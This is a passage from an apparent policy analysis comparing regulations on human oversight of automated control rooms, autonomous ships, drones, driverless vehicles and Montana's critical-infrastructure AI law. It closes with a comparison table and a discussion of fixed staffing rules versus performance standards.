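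- **Authority.** The company must put in writing what a controller may decide in normal running, in abnormal conditions and in an emergency.

After Marshall, the NTSB recommended that control-room staff train as a team. In 2017 the regulator required companies to train controllers alongside the colleagues they work with. It also made them define the role and qualifications of anyone who can overrule a controller, which addresses the confusion over authority at Marshall. But Enbridge's staff bypassed its written ten-minute rule, so putting authority in writing doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

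On the North American grid, the main requirement is that individual operators be qualified. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards that are mandatory in the United States. These require companies to use certified operators in the control-room positions that run the high-voltage grid. Operators must pass an exam to get the certificate and keep up their training to retain it. Their employer must also list the tasks that matter for reliability and verify that each operator can do them. Pipeline controllers have no comparable national certificate, and their own companies qualify them.

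NERC's standards let an operator issue instructions to a power station or another company, which must comply unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. The standards also require that operators be warned when their alarm software stops working. Ohio's operators had no such warning in 2003. The standards don't set a general limit on shift lengths, so the pipeline rules are stricter on fatigue.

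These rules regulate the operator's job instead of a particular technology, which has the advantage that they still apply when a company installs AI in a pipeline or grid control room. The annual workload check for pipelines and the task checks for grid operators come closer to proof that oversight works than anything in Articles 14 and 26, but neither requires a company to measure what share of leaks or bad switching proposals its staff would catch.

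### Autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships. The code came into force on 1 July for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, but it is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). Infomarine reports that IMO expects a binding version to take effect on 1 January 2032. Until then, each country decides how far to apply the code to ships under its flag.

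The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) requires every ship to have one human master responsible for it at any given time. The master must be aboard if anyone else is, but may otherwise work from a control centre on land. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote operation.

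The master is partly a validator and partly a supervisor. The navigation software can't use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval, but once the plan is approved, it may steer the ship by itself. The override must be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. The independence requirement resembles the engineers' rule that an alarm must not rely on the gauge whose failure it should reveal.

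IMO also asks that crew and remote operators "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, without risk to the task. Bainbridge would call this optimistic, since people who seldom steer a ship lose practice at it. To help with this, the code requires drills, enough time to understand the situation at a handover, and duties designed to keep people attentive, but it includes no way to measure attention. A country may also accept remote work in place of time at sea when an operator renews a certificate, so an operator could go years without standing on a ship's bridge.

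The manning rules set no maximum number of ships per operator. A centre that runs several ships needs a staffing document for each one, and a watchkeeping plan that every flag state concerned must approve. If a centre approved for one ship adds another, the authorities may need to review the original assumptions. This is a sensible approach to fan-out because it makes the company reconsider its staffing before a queue forms. The code also calls for a single alert per situation where practicable, and for an alarm when something abnormal affects more than one ship. Waymo added a similar warning only after the San Francisco blackout.

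Before certification, remote operators must take part in testing the system in real-case scenarios. Of the newer rules, this comes closest to requiring proof that operators catch faults. But the test need not measure how many faults they catch, and the code sets no pass mark for that.

### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), by contrast, proposed rules in August 2025 that would require training but no pilot's certificate for staff who operate drones beyond their sight. Under these rules, known as Part 108, an operations supervisor would be responsible for safety, and flight coordinators would monitor the drones where needed and intervene if necessary, according to Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance*. Companies with larger drones, or more of them, would need an operating certificate instead of a simpler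 permit, according to Mondaq.

The FAA argued that the drone industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention (quoted in DroneXL, 2025). This makes some sense, because a coordinator with several drones on a map can't fly each of them by hand. A traditional pilot's exam would therefore test the wrong skills.

Industry groups objected to losing the option of direct control, warning that coordinators could give only high-level commands through the automation (DLA Piper, 2025). Such commands may be useless if the automation has failed. Keeping manual control would help only if coordinators had recent practice at flying and noticed the fault in time, and a company that expects them never to fly is unlikely to provide that practice.

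The rule isn't final. The FAA sent it to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still under federal review on 3 December, shortly before its deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final text may differ from the proposal on any of these points.

### Driverless cars and trucks

American law has detailed rules for drivers but very few for people who advise a vehicle. A truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, and the company can legally treat them as non-drivers because they only give advice. Federal vehicle safety standards don't specify what licence remote assistants must hold, where they must work or how many vehicles each may serve.

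States have filled some of the gap. California's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars required remote operators to hold the right class of licence and complete the company's training. Texas, where Aurora hauls freight, passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to tell emergency services how to reach a support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle is operating. A specialist who leaves a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes might still count as available under the Texas law.

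California's 2026 time limits for answering first responders and clearing an emergency zone are much better on this point. They are *performance standards*, which specify a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. The city can also check compliance against its own phone records. However, the limits cover only speed, and a fast answer can be wrong, as the one in Austin was.

In Congress, Senator Markey has sponsored the Stay in Your Lane Act, a bill that would require manufacturers to define the conditions in which their vehicles can drive safely and bar the vehicles from driving in any others. This would turn an engineering limit into a legal one. The bill might keep a car off a flooded street that its maker had ruled out, but it would do little to prevent errors like the one in Austin, where the assistant gave a wrong answer while the car was on an ordinary road in clear weather.

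### Montana's missing off switch

Montana has a law specifically about AI that controls critical infrastructure, but it requires little. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the deployer of a system that wholly or partly controls such a facility must write a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. The deployer does not have to develop the policy until after it deploys the system, and a plan written to meet federal requirements also counts.

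The original bill was much stricter. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that it would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, but legislators removed this requirement. An earlier draft, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), would also have required deployers to test a plan every year for running the facility without AI, and so to produce evidence that people could still do the job. The enacted section doesn't mention human control.

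Switching off the software that runs a water plant could interrupt the supply, so the draft required deployers to consider such disruption. Its shutdown duty also covered only the ability to shut the system down, so a company could have kept the AI running whenever that was safer.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Status | Presence or competence | Nearest thing to proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Competent reviewers with authority | Oversight must be "effective", with no set measure |
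| US pipeline rules | In force | Trained, rested controllers with written authority | Yearly check of controllers' workload |
| NERC grid standards | In force | Certified operators | Verified ability to do each listed task |
| IMO ship code | Voluntary; binding version expected in 2032 | A master, and operators qualified like seafarers | Operators take part in realistic tests |
| US drone proposal | Not final on 3 December 2026 | A supervisor and trained staff, without pilot certificates | Approval process for the drone, not its supervisor |
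| California's emergency limits | Adopted April 2026 | Left to the company | 30-second answer; two minutes to direct cars away |
| Montana's law | Enacted 2025 | None | A written policy |

### Fixed rules or performance standards?

Regulators disagree about whether to set requirements for the people who assist autonomous cars or for the results they achieve. A fixed rule might require assistants to hold an American driving licence or work in the United States, or require one assistant for every 20 cars. A performance standard might instead limit how long cars wait for help or how often assistants give wrong answers.

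The best argument for fixed rules is that outsiders can enforce them without the company's data. The companies wouldn't tell Markey how often people help their vehicles, and a regulator can't enforce a limit on errors without knowing the error rate. But anyone can check a staffing rule by counting the people in the room. Fixed rules also apply before the first accident, whereas a regulator may discover that a company has missed a performance target only after somebody has been hurt.

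The case for performance standards is that fixed rules can miss the cause of the harm. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the school bus was in Michigan, so a ban on overseas staff wouldn't have prevented it. A fixed staffing ratio doesn't account for changes in how often cars need help. If each car runs for half an hour between requests and an answer takes 20 seconds, one assistant can serve 91 cars. In the earlier blackout example, where each car ran for only a minute between requests, one assistant could serve four. A limit of 20 cars per assistant would require more than four times the staff needed on the ordinary day, but provide only a fifth of the staff needed in the blackout.

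A better reason than competence for a location rule is that regulators can more easily inspect an office and question its staff when both are in their own country. Security is another reason, since the staff see live footage of city streets. But authorities can sometimes investigate a foreign control room too. Enbridge ran its American pipeline from Canada, and American investigators still obtained its call transcripts and interviewed its operators.

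Performance standards work better where reviewers make the same decision often, provided the company has to hand over the data. A large robotaxi company handles so many requests that it could measure its remote assistants' error rate within days, and a regulator could audit a sample. A company with two autonomous ships may go years without a dangerous encounter, so it could never collect enough cases to support a claim of a low miss rate. For the ships, the best evidence available is qualifications, rest rules and simulator tests.

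Nuclear regulation offers a way to combine staffing ratios with performance tests. NuScale had to test its crews to support its plan to use far fewer operators than the standard American rules required. A transport regulator could set a cautious ratio of vehicles to assistants and relax it for any company that passed a surge test with seeded errors. Companies would then have a reason to publish their results, and those that preferred to keep them secret could hire more people. Such a rule would also answer part of Green's objection to oversight mandates, because a company couldn't justify a larger fleet just by having a reviewer present.
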